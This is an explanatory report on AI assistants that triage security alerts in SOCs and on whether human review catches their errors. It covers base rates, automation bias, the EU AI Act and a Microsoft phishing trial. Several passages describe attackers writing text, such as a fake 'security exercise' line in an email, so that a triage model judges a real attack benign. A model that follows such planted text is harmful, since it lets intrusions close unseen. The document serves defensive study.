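# Human Oversight of AI Security Triage Under Attack

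## How AI triage of security alerts works

A security operations center (SOC) is the team that watches an organization's computers, networks and accounts for signs of attack. Most of its work starts with alerts, which are notices from detection tools that something may be an attack. A large organization can get thousands of alerts a day, nearly all harmless, so the team must first decide which to close, which to investigate and in what order. This is called triage. Until recently, junior analysts did most of it by hand, with some help from fixed filtering rules. Many SOCs now use an AI triage assistant, usually built around a large language model, that reads the alert and the evidence around it and either proposes a decision or makes it. Human analysts are supposed to catch the assistant's mistakes.

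Attackers write much of what the AI reads. If an attacker can get the AI to judge a real attack benign, the alert may close before a person sees it.

### One alert, from detection tool to closure

An intrusion detection system, software that watches for suspicious activity, might pick up unusual traffic on a web server and raise an alert whose entire text is "Suspicious behaviour". *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026) centers its experiment on this alert, as an example of a detector that spots anomalies but explains little. The alert waits for a tier-1 analyst in the SIEM (security information and event management system), a searchable store where the security operations center (SOC) keeps the logs from its machines. The analyst either closes the alert or escalates it to a higher tier. Tier 2 investigates incidents, and tier 3 does forensics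 and hunts for threats that no tool has flagged. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes this division of labor.

The analyst mostly checks context: what the machine is for, whether and how often the same rule has fired on it before, what else the network address or user account did in the past half hour, and whether a run of failed logins ended in a successful one. Many alerts turn out to be what *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) calls benign triggers, where the rule matched the pattern it was meant to match but the activity is legitimate in that organization, such as an administrator's routine network scan. The analyst can't tell whether the activity is legitimate from the alert text alone.

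A language-model assistant does the same work through search tools. In the workflow of Eilertsen and colleagues, a fixed query first counts the events in the logs and lists the busiest addresses and the most frequent detection signatures. The model receives this overview with the alert and plans a search using up to four ready-made database queries, optionally one of its own, and a keyword search through plain-text logs for words like "failure". In a second call, the model summarizes the results. In a third, it receives only that summary and returns a verdict of malicious, benign or uncertain, or requests another round of searching. Anything the summary leaves out can't affect the verdict, and an analyst who checks the verdict by reading the summary won't see it either.

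Commercial products work in a similar way. Microsoft's documentation describes a Defender agent that starts automatically when a supported alert appears. Supported alerts are mainly emails that employees have reported as phishing, with some cloud and identity alerts in preview. The agent writes a verdict, a plain-language explanation and a diagram of the steps behind it. It leaves the incident open for an analyst if the verdict is malicious, but closes the alert without requiring a person to review it first if the verdict is benign, which is called automatic closure. Analysts can find the agent's cases by a tag, overrule a classification and, for email alerts, save the correction to guide future verdicts, but by then any alert the agent judged benign is already closed.

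These investigations can go wrong even when no one tries to deceive the agent. Tsegai and colleagues ran five common agent designs on 1,247 alerts from a recorded four-day attack, all using GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. The best design missed 40.4% of the attack alerts and the worst missed 70.2%. Accuracy depended heavily on whether the searches found anything. One design, ReAct, which uses each search result to guide the next search, dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned no records, against 30.3% when at least one search returned something. An empty result may only mean that the agent looked in the wrong place. Current models probably search better than GPT-4.1, but the experiment doesn't show by how much.

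### What the attacker gets to write

Most of the evidence in a SOC is a mixture. Outsiders supply some of the fields, and the defender's own systems supply the rest.

| Material | What an outsider can write | What the defender's systems add |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Display name, subject, body, links, attachments | Arrival time, results of sender-authentication checks |
| Web server log | Requested address, parameters, browser description | Time, response code, connecting address |
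| Login log | The username someone typed | Time, success or failure, connecting address |
| File | Contents, name, comments, embedded metadata | Digital fingerprint, where and when it appeared |

The phishing agent, as Microsoft describes it, evaluates the meaning of the email's text and inspects its links and files. Nearly all of that is in the middle column. Logs can also contain an attacker's text, because a web server records whatever address a visitor requests. *Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* (2026) describes Sieve, a tool in which a language model writes code to search logs, and acknowledges that the log data may contain text an attacker has influenced. Sieve's prompt therefore instructs the model to treat sample lines as examples of a format and not as commands.

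The right-hand column is safer but not completely safe, because an intruder who already controls a machine can often alter its logs. Microsoft's list of supported alert types includes "Possible Log Tampering Activity Detected". Attackers use the middle column for purposes ranging from simple camouflage to prompt injection, which is text that gets the AI to treat it as an instruction or a trusted fact.

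### Two errors and an example SOC

A miss, or false negative, is a real attack judged benign. A false alarm, or false positive, is a harmless event judged malicious. UT Austin's *Intrusion Detection* lecture slides note that avoiding just one of these errors is easy. A system can avoid all misses by flagging everything, or all false alarms by flagging nothing. The practical effect of both errors depends on the base rate, which is the share of all alerts that are real attacks.

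A hypothetical SOC receives 10,000 alerts a day, of which 20 are real attacks, a base rate of 0.2%. Its AI catches 95% of the attacks and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless alerts.

| | Real attacks | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flags | 19 | about 200 | about 219 |
| AI closes | 1 | about 9,780 | about 9,781 |
| All alerts | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

Ten analysts work there, and each can review 32 alerts a day, or one every fifteen minutes of an eight-hour shift. Together they can review 320, enough for the 219 flagged alerts and 101 more. Without the AI, they would review about 3% of the queue.

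The example SOC has the alert volume of a large organization. Kohgadai (2026), in *State of AI in the SOC 2026*, a survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners, reports a median of roughly 100 alerts a day and a mean close to 1,000. (Kohgadai is marketing director at Prophet Security, which sells AI tools for SOCs.) Fifteen minutes per alert is fast, since the same survey reports a median of nearly 45 minutes for a thorough investigation, though triage can stop well short of that. The example also assumes a high rate of real attacks. Ndichu and colleagues cite a measurement from one large operation in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack. At that rate, the example SOC would have one real attack among its 10,000 alerts.

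### Why most flagged alerts are harmless

Of the 219 alerts that the AI flags, only 19, or about 9%, are real attacks, even though it classifies 95% of attacks and 98% of harmless alerts correctly. Harmless alerts far outnumber attacks, so the 2% that it wrongly flags amount to 200 false alarms.

Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), made this argument about intrusion detection systems long before anyone attached a language model to them. Write I for an intrusion and A for an alarm. Bayes' theorem gives the chance that an alarm is real:

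P(I | A) = P(I) × P(A | I) / [P(I) × P(A | I) + P(not I) × P(A | not I)]

For the example SOC this is 0.002 × 0.95 / (0.002 × 0.95 + 0.998 × 0.02), or 0.087.

Axelsson imagined a small installation with a few tens of workstations and one security officer. It produces a million audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. At base rates this low, the share of alarms that are real depends largely on the false alarm rate. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it caught only 70% of intrusions at the same false alarm rate, 58% of its alarms would still be real. But if the false alarm rate rose to 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, even if the detector caught every intrusion.

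The installation was hypothetical, and Axelsson acknowledged that he was guessing at the numbers. He also thought the officer would soon learn to ignore such alarms, but he based this on studies of operators in places like power stations and paper mills because he had no security experiments to draw on. The arithmetic doesn't depend on any of that. An AI triage assistant starts from a better position than his detector because the detection tools have already filtered out most of the harmless activity. The example SOC's base rate is a hundred times Axelsson's, yet ten out of eleven flagged alerts are still harmless.

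The same arithmetic makes the AI's closures look very reliable. In the example, 99.99% of them are correct, but this is weak evidence for the AI because a program that closed all 10,000 alerts unread would be correct 99.8% of the time. Axelsson also observed that when intrusions are so rare, a detector's silence is nearly always right, almost regardless of how many attacks it misses.

Published test scores also need adjusting for how rare attacks are in practice. After studying the five weak designs, Tsegai and colleagues built their own, AIDA. One agent commits to a verdict, a second challenges it without seeing the first agent's private reasoning, and a third judges between them, requiring stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. AIDA missed 3.1% of attack alerts and, judging by its scores, raised about 12 false alarms among 1,022 harmless alerts, so roughly 95% of what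 it escalated was real. But attacks made up 18% of the test alerts. In the example SOC, where attacks are much rarer, the same error rates would produce about 117 false alarms and 19 real catches, so 14% of escalated alerts would be real.

The test may also have been easy. Two web-server rules generated 220 of the 225 attack alerts in the sample and none of the harmless ones. A filter using only the rule number could have caught 97.8% of the attacks with no false alarms, slightly better than AIDA, though someone would have had to know in advance which two rules to pick. AIDA's result shows that the way an investigation is organized makes a big difference to one model's verdicts, but it is much weaker evidence that a real SOC would see a 3% miss rate.

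### Telling attacks from noise, and where to draw the line

Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s for problems such as spotting aircraft on radar, separates discrimination from threshold, which a raw error count mixes together. Suppose the AI gives every alert a suspicion score. Attacks tend to score high and harmless alerts low, but the two groups overlap. Discrimination is the ability to tell attacks from harmless alerts, measured by how far apart the two groups' scores are. The threshold is the score above which an alert is flagged rather than closed, which the SOC can change in a settings menu.

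The usual measure of discrimination is d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(share of attacks caught) − z(share of harmless alerts flagged)

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, and the formula assumes that both groups of scores follow bell curves of equal width. For the example SOC it gives 1.64 − (−2.05), or about 3.7. Hold d′ there, move only the threshold, and the following happens:

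| Setting | Attacks caught | Harmless alerts flagged | Misses per day | Alerts to review per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag fewer | 87% | 0.5% | 2.6 | about 67 |
| Example SOC | 95% | 2% | 1 | about 219 |
| Flag more | 99% | 8.5% | 0.2 | about 870 |

Raising the detection rate from 95% to 99% adds about 650 reviews a day and brings the queue to well over twice what ten analysts can handle. The right setting depends on how much harm a missed attack would do and what else the analysts could do with their time. Reducing both missed attacks and false alarms requires distinguishing attacks from harmless activity more accurately, through better evidence or better interpretation of it.

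A change in how readily a model escalates alerts can be mistaken for an improvement in its judgment. In Tsegai and colleagues' experiment, one design had the model review its own verdicts. The review turned 73 dismissals into escalations, but false alarms rose from 8 to 65. Overall, it corrected 16 wrong decisions and changed 79 right ones to wrong. Another design had the model write questions to check its own work. It then dismissed more alerts, and the number of attacks it caught fell from 121 to 67.

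Attackers can also try to influence the scores of their own alerts. The example SOC's 95% is an average over its 20 attacks, and there's no reason to expect the one it misses to be random.

### Where the person stands

People and AI can share the work in three broad ways. In the first, the AI proposes each decision, and no alert closes until an analyst approves. For the example SOC, this means 10,000 approvals a day, or about 29 seconds each if the ten analysts do nothing else. In the second, the AI acts on its own while an analyst watches and can stop or reverse a decision. This works only if something about a bad decision makes the analyst notice it in time. In the third, a person reviews all the closed alerts, or a sample of them, afterwards. This needs the least work from analysts, but it gives an attacker time to act before the review.

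A single SOC may well use different arrangements for different verdicts. When Microsoft's agent gives a malicious verdict, a person decides what to do about it. Its benign verdicts take effect immediately, so people can only supervise or review them.

Among the AI users in Kohgadai's survey, 57% said a person must review every verdict before the alert is closed, 40% said senior analysts spot-check a sample, and 5% said they have no formal process for checking (the categories overlap). No respondent gave the AI full autonomy. At the survey's median of 100 alerts a day, reviewing every verdict is at least possible.

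### How common AI triage is in 2026

Estimates run from about 1% to 79%, partly because the people collecting them asked about different things. Many of them also have something to sell. The SANS Institute, a security training company, published two of the surveys. Crowley (2026), in *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, surveyed people who work in security monitoring and operations, with the security vendor Horizon3.ai as sponsor. Bromiley (2026), in *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights*, surveyed only people whose organizations already used AI or planned to, which inflates the share of users. Bromiley and Kohgadai both work at Prophet Security. ISC2 (2026), a professional association, sells no triage tools. The estimates from the research firm Gartner are taken from *Our Take on the 2026 Gartner® Hype Cycle for Security Operations* (2026) by Dropzone AI, which sells the kind of agent in question.

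| Who collected it | Sells AI triage tools? | Basis | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowley, for SANS | No, but a security vendor sponsored it | 444 respondents | 79% use AI or machine learning tools; 36% have them in a defined SOC workflow |
| Bromiley, for SANS | The author's employer does | 536 respondents, all using or planning AI | 78% actively use AI in security |
| Kohgadai, for Prophet Security | Yes | 250 respondents | 40% run AI in the SOC; 56% are evaluating or piloting it |
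| ISC2 | No | 2025 workforce study | 28% have integrated AI tools into security operations |
| Gartner, via Dropzone AI | Gartner no, Dropzone AI yes | Market estimate, June 2026 | 1–5% penetration for stand-alone SOC agents; 20–50% for assistants inside existing products |

None of these figures covers alert triage alone. My best estimate from them is that in most SOCs someone uses AI for something, roughly a quarter to two-fifths of SOCs have made it a regular part of operations, and stand-alone agents that triage across all of a SOC's tools were still rare in mid-2026.

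Fewer people are willing to let AI triage alerts unsupervised than use it. In Bromiley's survey, 37% of respondents expressed confidence in AI alert triage without human interaction. In a separate ISC2 survey of 856 security professionals who use AI in their work, conducted in May 2026, 63% said they were spending more time reviewing or validating its output than a year earlier.

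## What makes human review meaningful

Extra hours of review make a SOC safer only if the reviewers catch the AI's wrong verdicts. Many people assume that they will. "Too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea," said Johannes Walter, a researcher at the German economics institute ZEW, in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*. The argument that a human reviewer makes AI triage safe has five premises:

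1. When the AI gives a wrong verdict, that verdict reaches a person.
2. The person has evidence that the attacker has not distorted.
3. The person has time to examine it.
4. The person is willing to disagree with the AI.
5. The person has the authority to change the outcome.

If all five conditions are met, the reviewer has a good chance of correcting the mistake before it does harm, but meeting only some of them doesn't help.

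### How each premise can fail

Whether a person sees a wrong verdict depends heavily on the kind of error. In the example SOC, analysts review every alert that the AI flags, so they see every false alarm. The day's one missed attack is among the 9,781 closed alerts, and analysts have time to review only 101 of them. If they choose at random, they have about a 1% chance of picking the missed attack, so even analysts who never made a mistake would find one roughly every three months. Human review in this SOC therefore corrects many false alarms but almost none of the missed attacks, which are the errors attackers want.

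Analysts need more than the original email to get undistorted evidence. Suppose a phishing email contains the sentence "This message is part of the IT department's spring security exercise", and the AI treats it as true. An analyst who opens the email reads the same false sentence. To catch the error, the analyst needs a source the sender couldn't have written, such as the security team's own calendar of exercises.

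The more alerts analysts review, the less time they have for each. If the example SOC's analysts had to approve every alert, they would have 29 seconds per alert, and few people can look up a calendar in another system and compare it with an email in that time.

An analyst with good evidence and plenty of time may still go along with the AI. People often let an automated recommendation replace their own search for evidence, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Agreement also looks sensible because nearly all of the AI's closures are right, so an analyst who doubts one is usually mistaken, and reopening the alert makes work for colleagues.

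A reviewer's authority depends partly on how clearly the organization assigns decisions. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026), a review of research from several sectors, uses the term "authority confusion" for designs that leave it unclear whether the person or the AI decides. Authority also depends on timing. An analyst who reopens an alert after an intruder has copied the customer database can no longer prevent the theft.

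The premises don't guarantee success even when they are all true, because analysts sometimes misread good evidence.

### A test of changed outcomes

One question covers all of this: if the AI's verdict were wrong, how likely is it that the review would change the outcome? "Outcome" here means what happens to the organization, such as whether the intruder gets the data, and not the label on the alert. The answer is a product of six probabilities, each one assuming that the earlier conditions hold:

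P(outcome changes | verdict wrong) = P(reaches a person) × P(sound evidence) × P(enough time) × P(willing to disagree) × P(authority in time) × P(judges correctly)

If each of the six factors is 90%, their product is only 53%. For a missed attack in the example SOC, the first factor is about 1%, so better training or a better screen layout can't raise the product above about 1%.

The words "if the verdict were wrong" matter because how often reviewers disagree with the AI is easier to measure but doesn't show whether they catch its mistakes. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws and policy documents, and describes guidance under which a decision counts as fully automated if the human agrees with the algorithm too often. That rule would mislead a SOC. An excellent reviewer in the example SOC would reject only the wrong closures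 and so agree with 99.99% of them, nearly the same rate as a reviewer who approved everything without looking.

A reviewer can also correct every wrong verdict by disagreeing with everything. Someone who flipped a coin to decide whether to reverse each closure would correct half of the misses, but would also reopen about 4,890 harmless alerts a day. The test should therefore measure how often review overturns correct verdicts as well as how often it corrects wrong ones. A SOC can estimate both rates by planting alerts with known answers in the queue.

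### Three hard cases

An analyst who approves 300 verdicts an hour spends 12 seconds on each. That is long enough to notice a benign verdict on an alert titled "Ransomware detected", but not to run a search. A well-disguised attack looks routine at a glance, so this review will almost never change the outcome for the attacks that most need a second look. The analyst may not notice that the review is ineffective, because someone approving the example SOC's closures at this rate would encounter a wrong one only about every 33 working hours.

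Speed alone doesn't show whether the review was meaningful. If 280 of the 300 alerts come from one administrator's nightly network scan, the analyst can spend fifteen minutes confirming that the scan is legitimate, approve those 280 together, and have more than two minutes for each of the other 20. The review of the 280 is then only as reliable as the grouping, because the analyst will also approve any attacker activity that was grouped with the scan.

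An analyst who sees only the AI's summary can check only whether the verdict follows from the AI's account of the evidence, even with ample time and full authority. This check catches bad reasoning, but it doesn't reveal whether the AI searched in the wrong place or copied a false statement from an attacker's email.

People with the authority to overrule an automated system can make things worse if they have bad evidence. One of the main cases in *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank. The automated system received that information, but the operators had to infer the level from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and made the accident worse by shutting off the backup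 pumps, which the automated system had correctly started.

The remaining case is an analyst who can object to an action but can't stop it. Whether this review is meaningful depends on how quickly an objection changes what the system does. Suppose an AI agent wrongly disconnects a hospital's appointment server from the network, and the analyst can only file an objection that a manager reads the next morning. Even if the analyst is right, the hospital loses a day of appointments. If the manager reads objections within ten minutes and usually acts on them, the arrangement might pass the test, because the analyst then has a slow kind of authority.

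### Who takes the blame

The analyst in the last case also risks being blamed, because an investigator will find the analyst's name on the ticket. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation and harms the nearest operator.

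Certification rules can produce this result without anyone intending it. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control, killing all 228 people on board. Under the certification standards that Elish describes, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. The autopilot had met that standard, which left only the pilots to blame. A contract that requires a human to verify every AI verdict could likewise put the blame on the analyst who approves 300 an hour.

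Elish's cases are illustrations, so they don't show how often human operators get the blame. In one case, blame fell on the manufacturer instead, after the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Elish thinks the manufacturer was blamed partly because months of inquiry had taken place before the story became public.

### Meaningful human control

Campaigners against autonomous weapons popularized the demand for "meaningful human control" without defining it precisely. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes a definition. It starts from the point that being "in the loop" isn't enough, since someone who presses a button by reflex when a light comes on controls very little. It then sets out two necessary conditions for meaningful control.

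The first, tracking, means that the system responds to the relevant facts and moral reasons of the people behind it. They borrow the idea from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that people know something only if they wouldn't believe it if it were false and would believe it if it were true. The test of changed outcomes has the same two parts, since the review should overturn a wrong verdict and leave a correct one alone. Their example of a failure is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by whether there was snow in the background. It did well on the photos it had, but it would call any husky in the snow a wolf. An AI triage assistant that marks emails as safe because they carry the company's usual footer has the same defect, and an attacker can copy the footer.

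The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may hold them responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but think the commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Neither group meets both parts of the condition. A SOC has the same gap if the vendor's engineers know that text in an email can fool the model, but the analyst who answers for its verdicts does not.

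Unlike the five premises, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account doesn't require anyone to review each decision. A SOC manager who lets the AI close only one type of alert, after confirming that outsiders can't write any of the evidence for it, may well have more control than one who makes analysts approve everything. But they say only that a system must respond reliably enough for its purpose, so a SOC still has to measure how often review corrects errors and decide how often is enough.

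### Green's critique and the best reply to it

Green argues that human oversight mostly doesn't work and that requiring it can do harm. Of the 41 policy documents he examines, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by automation, 14 stress human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. An organization can get around a restriction on "solely" automated decisions by adding a person who rubber-stamps the results. None of the seven defines "meaningful", but Green finds three recurring elements in them: reviewers should be able to overrule the algorithm, understand how it works, and avoid relying on it too much.

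He then argues that the evidence is against all three. Judges in several US jurisdictions already overrule risk scores, often by jailing defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing. Explanations can increase people's trust in recommendations that are wrong. Automation bias persists despite training and explicit instructions to verify.

He also complains that oversight rules make bad systems look acceptable and shift blame to the people who use them. Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the officers, even though the chief had said the system was wrong 96% of the time.

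The best reply to Green is that alert triage differs from the tasks behind much of his evidence. Many of his examples are forecasts, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, which nobody can check when the decision is made. Green reasons that people adopt algorithms because algorithms predict better than humans, so judging the output is harder than the original job. That seems right for forecasts, but an alert is about something that has already happened or is happening now, and checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. It may take a machine to pick one suspicious login out of 10,000, but a phone call to the employee can settle whether it was genuine. A reviewer who makes that call doesn't need to be smarter than the AI, because the call supplies evidence the AI didn't have.

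Green himself does not rule this out. He cites an evaluation in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. He says it is an open empirical question whether oversight can be improved, and he mentions promising methods, such as having people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's.

The reply works for a SOC where the five premises hold, but it doesn't show that they hold in any particular SOC. A facial recognition match is also a claim about the present that officers can check, yet the Detroit officers didn't check it properly. A SOC's position is harder because attackers can look for the kinds of alert that analysts check least. Green would put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the oversight and have them test it with real users before relying on it, and the reply doesn't remove that burden.

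### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European Union law requires a version of this oversight. The current text of *Article 14*, on the European Commission's page, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, overrule it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on it, which the article calls automation bias. Article 26 requires the organization using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

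These duties cover authority fairly well but willingness only weakly, because an analyst can know about automation bias and still have it. Article 14 sets no minimum time for a review and doesn't require evidence from outside the AI system. Its strictest rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places. Two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

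Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which followed a Commission proposal in November 2025, postponed it, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. It will now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products under the safety laws listed in Annex I. The regulation did not change Article 14's wording. Systems on the market before those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

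Most security triage tools probably aren't high-risk. The Annex III areas listed by the National Law Review include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Critical infrastructure is the closest fit, but it covers only "safety components", and recital 55 of the original Act, which guides interpretation but isn't binding, excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. The European Union's 2026 regulation also narrowed the definition, so tools used only for efficiency or automation don't count unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

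Some tools could still qualify. An agent that can disconnect control equipment at a water plant might count as a safety component, whatever its vendor calls it. A tool that scores employees' behavior to find insider threats might fall under the employment heading, which covers systems that monitor and evaluate workers. The Commission's guidelines on these classifications were still a draft in July 2026, according to *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a client alert from the law firm Paul, Weiss.

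## Overtrust: when analysts accept a wrong verdict

Under Article 14, overseers should stay aware of automation bias, but a SOC also needs to know how often that bias lets an attack through. The best figure so far comes from a Microsoft trial that showed professional analysts deliberately wrong verdicts. When the AI called a phishing email harmless, analysts who saw that verdict missed the email 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts who reviewed the same set of emails without the AI.

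The gap between those two numbers measures overtrust, or accepting an AI verdict that the available evidence should have led the analyst to reject. The evidence must have been good enough, because most of the unaided analysts used it to reach the right answer.

### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias overlaps with complacency, which means checking a system too little because it usually works. An analyst shows automation bias by approving a "benign" verdict without opening the email, and complacency by no longer reviewing alerts the AI has closed because last month's closures were fine.

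Researchers also distinguish between commission and omission errors. People make a commission error when they act on a wrong recommendation, for example by locking an employee's account because the AI mislabeled a login as malicious. They make an omission error when they miss a problem that the system failed to flag.

A benign verdict on a real attack falls between the two. An analyst who reads and approves the verdict follows a wrong recommendation and also misses the attack. If the AI closes the alert automatically, there is no recommendation to follow, and the analyst can find the attack only by searching without an alert to guide them.

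### The cockpit experiments

Much of this research goes back to a simulated-cockpit experiment that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999 as *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details. Eighty students used a joystick to track a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever one of these required a response. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions on how to respond. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could be wrong, but said the gauges and map never were. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

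Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions (65%), although the correct reading was on the same screen. The 65% has no comparison group because students without the aid received no instructions from it.

These students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. The students who relied on it most tended to feel that it had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map. People also performed better overall with the aid, giving 88.7 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.7 without it. Removing it would have prevented most of the omission errors but lowered the total score.

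Aviation Today (2000) describes a related simulation in which professional pilots did no better. Nearly all of them shut down an engine after a false fire message. They knew of five other indicators of an engine fire, and they said afterwards that the message alone wasn't enough to diagnose a fire.

In a follow-up, Skitka tested several remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Adding a second crew member, putting the word "Verify" on every instruction, or telling students that they must check made no difference to either kind of error. Teaching students about omission and commission errors reduced only commission errors. These students followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

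Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the existing experiments in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They concluded that attention is central to both complacency and automation bias. Complacency appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention, as they normally do for an analyst with a queue. Experts are susceptible too, and neither practice nor instructions reliably solve the problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes more recent research that found automation bias with AI, including in medical diagnosis, and adds that the size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

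### Remedies proposed for SOCs

*Automation Bias and Complacency in Security Operation Centers* (Tilbury and Flowerday, 2024), a review of 48 articles, describes analysts who come to rely too heavily on automation and stop seeking information that would confirm or contradict it. Most of its proposed remedies give the analyst more information, such as the reasons for a verdict, the tool's accuracy over time, its confidence in each recommendation and the options it rejected. The companion review *Humans and Automation* recommends automating well-defined processes and less severe threats more heavily and leaving ambiguous ones to analysts.

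This advice is reasonable, but it comes from reading the literature rather than watching analysts handle wrong verdicts. The rule for dividing the work also assumes that threats that look minor are minor, and attackers have good reason to make serious threats look minor.

Analysts may not want to review an AI's verdicts, an arrangement that splits the work between human and machine. Tilbury and Flowerday (2025), in *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers*, surveyed 720 analysts and found that they preferred either fully human or fully automated handling and had little desire for anything in between.

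### The Microsoft trial

Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested the Microsoft agent that sorts employees' phishing reports. Bono works at Microsoft, but the 167 security analysts who took part came from outside the company. He assigned them at random to three groups:

- The control group (52 analysts) got their emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
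- The AI group (56) saw the agent's verdict and a short explanation for every email. The emails it called malicious came first.
- The blind group (59) got their emails in the same order as the AI group, but saw no verdicts and didn't know that an AI had done the sorting.

The emails came from a set of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, 11 of them malicious. The agent had judged all 93 correctly, so Bono introduced errors for the analysts to catch. He reversed the verdict on some emails and attached explanations that fitted the new verdicts. For example, he gave a malicious email posing as Microsoft 365 the explanation for a genuine Microsoft 365 message.

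Each analyst judged 25 emails. Four malicious and 19 harmless emails had correct verdicts. The other two had planted wrong verdicts, with a malicious email marked benign and a harmless one marked malicious. Bono told the AI group how accurate the agent was: "Malicious verdicts are 80% correct; Not Malicious verdicts are 95% correct." These figures match the queue, where four of the five malicious verdicts and 19 of the 20 benign ones were right.

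For every email, analysts could open a folder containing a screenshot, the text, a list of links and any attachments. They earned four points for each malicious email they identified and one point for each harmless one. Those who made a good-faith effort got between $35 and $85, depending on how they ranked in accuracy and speed.

| Email | AI's verdict | AI group agreed | Control group gave the same answer | Difference |
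|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious (correct) | 88% | 82% | 6 points, not significant |
| Harmless | Benign (correct) | 86% | 65% | 21 points |
| Harmless | Malicious (planted error) | 54% | 48% | 6 points, not significant |
| Malicious | Benign (planted error) | 46% | 17% | 29 points |

The control group never saw the verdicts, so its column shows how often analysts reached the same answer on their own. Analysts caught 83% of the malicious emails in the last row without the AI and 54% with it. Seeing a wrong benign verdict therefore cut the chance that an analyst caught a malicious email by about a third.

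With the AI, analysts found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute of work, assuming the agent makes no mistakes and 12% of emails are malicious, as in Microsoft's sample. If 20% are malicious and the agent is only 80% accurate, the gain falls to 3.1 times. Bono calculated both figures by combining the AI group's answers on the flagged emails with the agent's own verdicts on the rest, which assumes that analysts never open an email the agent calls benign.

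About 83% of the gain came from leaving out the emails judged benign, and the other 17% came from showing analysts verdicts and explanations. This makes sense, because an analyst working through unsorted reports opens eight or nine emails for every malicious one.

The trial's other headline figure, a 77% improvement in accuracy, also assumes an agent without errors. It refers to the F1 score, which combines the share of malicious emails caught with the share of flagged emails that are malicious. Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. With an 80%-accurate agent, analysts caught 70% of malicious emails under this arrangement, against 79% for the control group. After adjusting for experience, Bono estimated the difference at four percentage points, which was not statistically significant. He concluded that the productivity gains did not reduce protection, but the result does not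 support so strong a claim, because a trial of this size could easily miss a real loss of a few points.

### Why deference was one-sided

The AI group accepted wrong benign verdicts but treated wrong malicious ones much as the control group did. The obvious explanation is that analysts had more reason to trust benign verdicts, which were right 95% of the time, than malicious ones, which were right 80% of the time.

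But that can't be the whole explanation. The scoring rewarded accepting both kinds of verdict, so analysts who cared only about their pay would have accepted the malicious verdicts too. An analyst who copied every verdict without opening an email would have earned 35 of the 40 available points and finished first. Based on the average rates in the table, the AI group earned about 33 points and the control group about 29.

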